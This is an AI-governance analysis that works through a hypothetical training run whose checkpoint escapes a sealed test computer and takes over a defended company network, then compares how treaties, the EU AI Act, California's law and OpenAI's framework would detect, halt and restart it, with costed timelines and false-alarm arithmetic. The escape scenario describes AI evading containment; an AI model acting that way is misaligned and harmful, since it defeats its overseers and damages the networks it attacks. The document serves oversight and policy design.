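Suppose a company has a licence to train a language model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, under a compute cap of 10²⁴. The checkpoint saved at the end of day 4 turns out to have a forbidden ability. Given only a general goal, it escapes from its sealed test computer, devises a new kind of attack and takes over a well-defended copy of a company network. The run may continue under the compute rule but must stop under the capability rule.

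The data centre is in California. The company wants to sell the model in the EU and has used only methods that its licence allows. Each set of rules applies as if it were the only one in force. The example deliberately uses a clear case of a dangerous ability. ControlAI's prohibitions cover the escape, and the attack meets OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability.

### Seven days or seventeen hours

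The company trains on a thousand H100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of a chip's top speed in an 8-bit number format, which comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for one H100 and 10¹⁸ for a thousand:

6 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 7 days

By the end of day 4, the run has used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 58 per cent of its total, and has 71 hours left. If ten thousand chips work ten times as fast, the whole run takes about 17 hours and reaches the same checkpoint in under 10 hours, with 7 hours left.

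| Step | Time allowed | With 71 hours left | With 7 hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff receive and assess a security alert | 1 hour | In time | In time |
| Inspectors reach the data centre from an international airport (MIRI draft, suggested limit) | 12 hours | In time | Too late |
| A state admits a challenge inspection (MIRI draft) | 24 hours | In time | Too late |
| A state acknowledges a complaint (MIRI draft) | 36 hours | In time | Too late |
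| A state explains itself (MIRI draft) | 5 days | Too late | Too late |
| A company notifies the European Commission | 2 weeks | Too late | Too late |
| A company replies to the Commission before a fine | At least 21 days | Too late | Too late |

These times leave out most of the testing, which may be the slowest step. OpenAI tested Astra for a few days before it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, and tests of that length could use up all 71 hours. The MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and the EU's AI Act set no deadline for the most important decisions.

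Evaluators also need checkpoints often enough, because an ability could emerge just after they have taken one. The longest interval that still leaves time to act is:

interval = (FLOP allowed after the ability emerges ÷ FLOP per hour) − hours needed to test and stop

A thousand chips perform 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP an hour. If the ability emerges at the end of day 4, 71 hours of the run remain. Tests take 24 hours and a decision takes 12, so if the aim is only to stop the run before it finishes, checkpoints can be at most 35 hours apart. For the same run on ten thousand chips, no interval is short enough, because testing and deciding take five times as long as the rest of the run.

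Stopping just before the end achieves little, since the model is nearly complete by then. A stricter regime could allow 10²³ FLOP after the ability emerges, the most post-training that the MIRI draft permits on an existing model. A thousand chips would use that up in 28 hours and ten thousand in less than 3, so a 36-hour procedure would be too slow in both cases.

A quick automated screening test would help. If it took an hour, and stopping the run took another, checkpoints could be up to 26 hours apart on a thousand chips (about 9 × 10²² FLOP) and up to 47 minutes apart on ten thousand (about 3 × 10²² FLOP). The full tests could then take place while the run is stopped. The larger cluster does more training while the evaluators work, so a single interval in FLOP wouldn't suit both.

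The run could instead pause at every checkpoint until evaluators clear it to continue. If testing took a day after each 10²³ FLOP, the run would stop five times before the end. That would lengthen the seven-day run to twelve days and the 17-hour run to almost six days.

### Who could stop the run

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause the run at once, but it doesn't have to. The Director-General could make a halt mandatory by lowering the cap to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which the run has already passed, but the American government could veto the change. After a mandatory halt, the run could resume only with the technical body's approval.

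Miotti's treaty is stricter on paper because its ban on dangerous systems covers those that pose a severe risk to national or global security. The company would have to share its evidence of the ability, and a state that suspected such a project would have to report it to the UN Security Council. Neither duty has a deadline in hours or days.

The run also breaks ControlAI's prohibition on systems that can escape. But it is too small to need ControlAI's training licence, so the company doesn't have to prepare the shutdown procedures required of applicants. In the British version, those procedures must match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

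The run uses 6 per cent of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That is normally enough for the model to count as general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk. The run uses 0.6 per cent of California's compute threshold.

The table compares eight sets of rules. It assumes that the run falls within Dalrymple's inspected band, that the safety institutes have set their threshold at 10²³ FLOP, and that the company has adopted OpenAI's framework. "SILENT" means that the provisions on stopping a run don't settle the point.

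| Rules | Governing rule | First outsider able to stop it | Must they? | What stops | If nobody decides | Appeal | Who permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Power to pause licensed runs | Technical body | No | The run or a class of runs | Run continues | SILENT for the company, though either power can veto | Technical body |
| Miotti's treaty | Ban on highly dangerous AI of any size | National government | Yes | Development and use of the system | SILENT | SILENT | SILENT |
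| Dalrymple's rules | Danger compared with precautions | Inspector | No | The run | Run continues | Yes, but SILENT on who hears it | SILENT |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban on systems that can escape | National regulator | No | The run or the whole project | Run continues | SILENT | SILENT |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes' finding of unacceptable risk | National government | Yes, after a finding | That model's development | Run continues | SILENT | SILENT |
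| EU AI Act | Designation for systemic risk | Nobody clearly, though the Commission might try interim measures | No | SILENT on training | Run continues | Reassessment after six months, or a court | SILENT |
| California's SB 53 | None, because the run is below the gate | Nobody | No | SILENT | Run continues | SILENT | SILENT |
| OpenAI's framework | Critical threshold at any size | Nobody, only the company's staff | Yes, until safeguards are good enough | Work that lacks the safeguards | Pause for a suspected breach, SILENT for a test result | SILENT | The company |

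Two treaties oblige a government to stop the run, but neither sets a deadline. Only the MIRI draft and OpenAI's framework specify who can restart the run, and under OpenAI's framework that is the company itself. The lack of an appeals process is a problem for inspectors as well as companies, because a company that cannot formally contest a halt will take its complaint to a friendly minister.

### What a halt leaves unsettled

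Once the run stops, the company still has the dangerous checkpoint from day 4 and the earlier one from day 3. Training from the day-3 checkpoint to the dangerous one takes only 24 hours, or about two and a half hours on ten thousand chips. A halt that covers only the day-4 checkpoint is easy to undo, so the order should cover every checkpoint from the run.

In the MIRI draft, inspectors can't take data or storage devices out of the facility. The technical body can ask for a checkpoint and test it at its own site or a monitored data centre, but the company keeps its copies. The inspectors could instead have the company encrypt all the checkpoints and split the key with them, so neither could open the files alone. This would also make it harder for a rival government to copy the model. The regulator in *A Narrow Path* could have the system deleted, but nobody could reverse that if the test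 turned out to be wrong.

Other licensees may be using the same method. The technical body holds the training code for every declared run above 10²² FLOP, so it could search that code for the method. A licensee must also report any small changes it makes to its training procedure during a run, which could help inspectors identify what produced the ability. The inspectors would have to work quickly, because a competitor that starts on ten thousand chips on the day of the alarm would reach the same point in under ten hours.

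Warning other licensees about the method also tells them that it works. The technical body could stop their runs without giving a reason, but a company that has to stop on the same day as its rival may guess why. Under the MIRI draft, each state sets up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries that count as restricted research. The draft also bans publishing or teaching research the technical body has prohibited. But the technical body passes everything it learns to both the United States and China, so at least two governments would know about the method.

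American law has some precedents for this kind of secrecy. Scher and colleagues mention a 1951 law that lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. They also note that courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally treat nuclear information as secret when private researchers produce it. A 1979 case about a magazine's plan to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have settled this, but the government dropped it. An AI company that wanted to publish its method could raise the same question, and the method could spread while the courts considered the case.

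A training halt also does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. If the new method works in post-training, someone could apply it to an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. A run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would take less than four days on sixteen H100s, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report it. Withdrawing online access to a dangerous model works only if the company controls all the copies.

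The company can also truthfully say that it obeyed its licence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat compute as a sign of whether harm was foreseeable. A modest compute total would then help the company defend its conduct before day 4. It would help much less afterwards, because the company then knows from a test result what the model can do.

The fairest rule would make stopping the run a condition of the licence rather than a punishment. A company would pay no fine for reaching the capability, but would face severe penalties for continuing or for hiding the result. If reaching the capability were an offence, companies would have a good reason not to look for it.

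### A false alarm

Now suppose the test was misleading. An engineer had left the test computer connected to the wider network, and the model took its attack from a report in its training data. The same checkpoint fails when given a properly sealed computer and a network with unfamiliar flaws.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company could restart the run as soon as it had this second result. Under Dalrymple's rules it could appeal, and under the MIRI draft it would have to wait until the technical body considered the run safe. Neither process has a deadline. If the Commission had designated the model, the company couldn't ask for a reassessment for six months, 26 times as long as the whole run, though it could continue training in the meantime. Under *A Narrow Path*, the regulator might already have had the model deleted. The regulator should wait for a second test before ordering deletion.

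A more convincing test could take too long to help. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to start with evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers to act, and work backwards to a practical test. The example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, which would be very hard to complete within seven days. Researchers could instead run trials on earlier models and use the results to calibrate a fast screening test.

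At MIRI's figure of around a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, the example run costs about $600,000, or $86,000 a day. A false alarm that halts it for two days therefore costs about $170,000 if the chips sit idle. A two-day halt on ten thousand chips costs $1.7 million, nearly three times the price of the example run.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. If each screening test has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, six tests during the seven-day run give about a 6 per cent chance of a needless halt. The 17-hour run needs about 21 tests, which give a 19 per cent chance. Repeating a positive test before stopping would remove some random errors, but it wouldn't correct a flaw in the test.

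The burden would also fall more heavily on small companies. During a false alarm, a large company could use its chips to serve customers, while a small one that had rented chips for the week would lose the money. An article on AI licensing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that overbroad restrictions could entrench a handful of powerful companies or halt progress unnecessarily.

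### A run below the monitored band

Suppose instead that methods have improved, and a developer reaches the same ability with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1/75 of the compute used in the licensed run. Getting there would take about 3.9 years if efficiency triples each year, or about 1.6 years if it grows 16-fold each year. Sixteen H100s could complete the run in six days, and the MIRI draft leaves both the run and the chips unmonitored.

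Nobody has to test the checkpoint, so the ability may go unnoticed. Even if someone finds it, the technical body's power to pause the run is doubtful, because the draft lets developers train below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval". The Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold at once, and the developer would then be training without the required approval, but someone would have to raise the alarm within six days.

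An employee might report the run. The MIRI draft protects people who report activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if those activities don't break the agreement. States must offer asylum to such whistleblowers and their families, and a confidentiality contract can't prevent them from reporting. This is a real safeguard in a company with hundreds of employees, but a much weaker one when three friends are training a model in a rented office.

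If the developer trains with the 32-bit operations that Miotti's treaty counts, the treaty covers this run better because its regulated band starts at 10²¹ FLOP. The treaty's ban on dangerous systems would also apply, as would the prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*, but none of these bans requires anyone to test a run this small.

European law covers this run less well than the original run. At 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, the model is below the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, so the Commission might not be able to designate it. California's law still doesn't apply. A company with a framework like OpenAI's would have to respond to the ability whatever the model's size, but a developer with sixteen chips probably has no framework.

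### Automatic and discretionary halts

A halt can be automatic, triggered by a test result, or discretionary, with an official weighing the result first. False alarms do more harm when halts are automatic, but a dangerous run is more likely to finish if an official has to decide whether to stop it.

Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, H the expected harm from letting the run continue while officials decide, and C the cost of a needless halt. Stopping at once is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must be above:

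C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that letting a dangerous run continue has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so H is $10 million. A two-day halt on a thousand chips costs $170,000. The break-even value of p is then about 1.7 per cent, so an automatic halt is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 60 is right. The 1 per cent is invented, but even with H fifty times smaller, the halt would still be worthwhile if half the alarms were right.

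Leaving the chips idle for six months would cost about $16 million, so with the same figure for harm, the alarm would have to be right about 60 per cent of the time to justify the halt. The cost would be lower if the company could use the chips for something else. Still, a single screening test is a poor reason to stop a run for six months, though it is enough to justify a two-day halt.

A halt that covers other licensees also requires more evidence. Stopping a hundred similar runs for two days costs about $17 million, which is as worthwhile as stopping the first run only if the others are just as likely to reach the ability. The technical body could first require every licensee using the method to submit its latest checkpoint for screening within hours, then stop only the runs that fail screening or whose licensees don't reply.

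The main danger of a discretionary halt is delay. An official who has to justify stopping a licensed run will want strong evidence, and OpenAI took 25 days to get from suspicion to a finding on its own model. In that time, a thousand chips could finish the example run and two more of the same size. Officials would still need some discretion for dangers that the listed tests don't cover.

The automatic controls proposed so far mostly respond to compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical compute threshold, partly through automated hardware controls. If that threshold were the cap, the button would not stop the example run. But a regime could connect similar controls to capability tests. Under Aguirre's plan, chips need regular permission to keep computing. Each permission could cover 10²³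 FLOP, and the next could depend on a checkpoint passing the screening test. The run would then stop by default if the company did not submit a checkpoint or the evaluators did not test it.

Stopping by default has a precedent in the American meat industry. Scher and colleagues point out that producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A slaughterhouse therefore has to stop when the inspector is absent, even if nobody suspects a problem with the meat.

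Under this arrangement, slow evaluators could keep a harmless run stopped for weeks. It would be better to keep the run stopped until the second test is done, and have the regime pay for the idle chips if the alarm proves false, than to set a deadline after which the run resumes automatically. A deadline would also prevent long delays, but it would give the company a reason to obstruct the test. A thousand idle chips would cost the regime $86,000 a day, so the evaluators would have a reason to hurry, and a small company could afford to report a worrying result.
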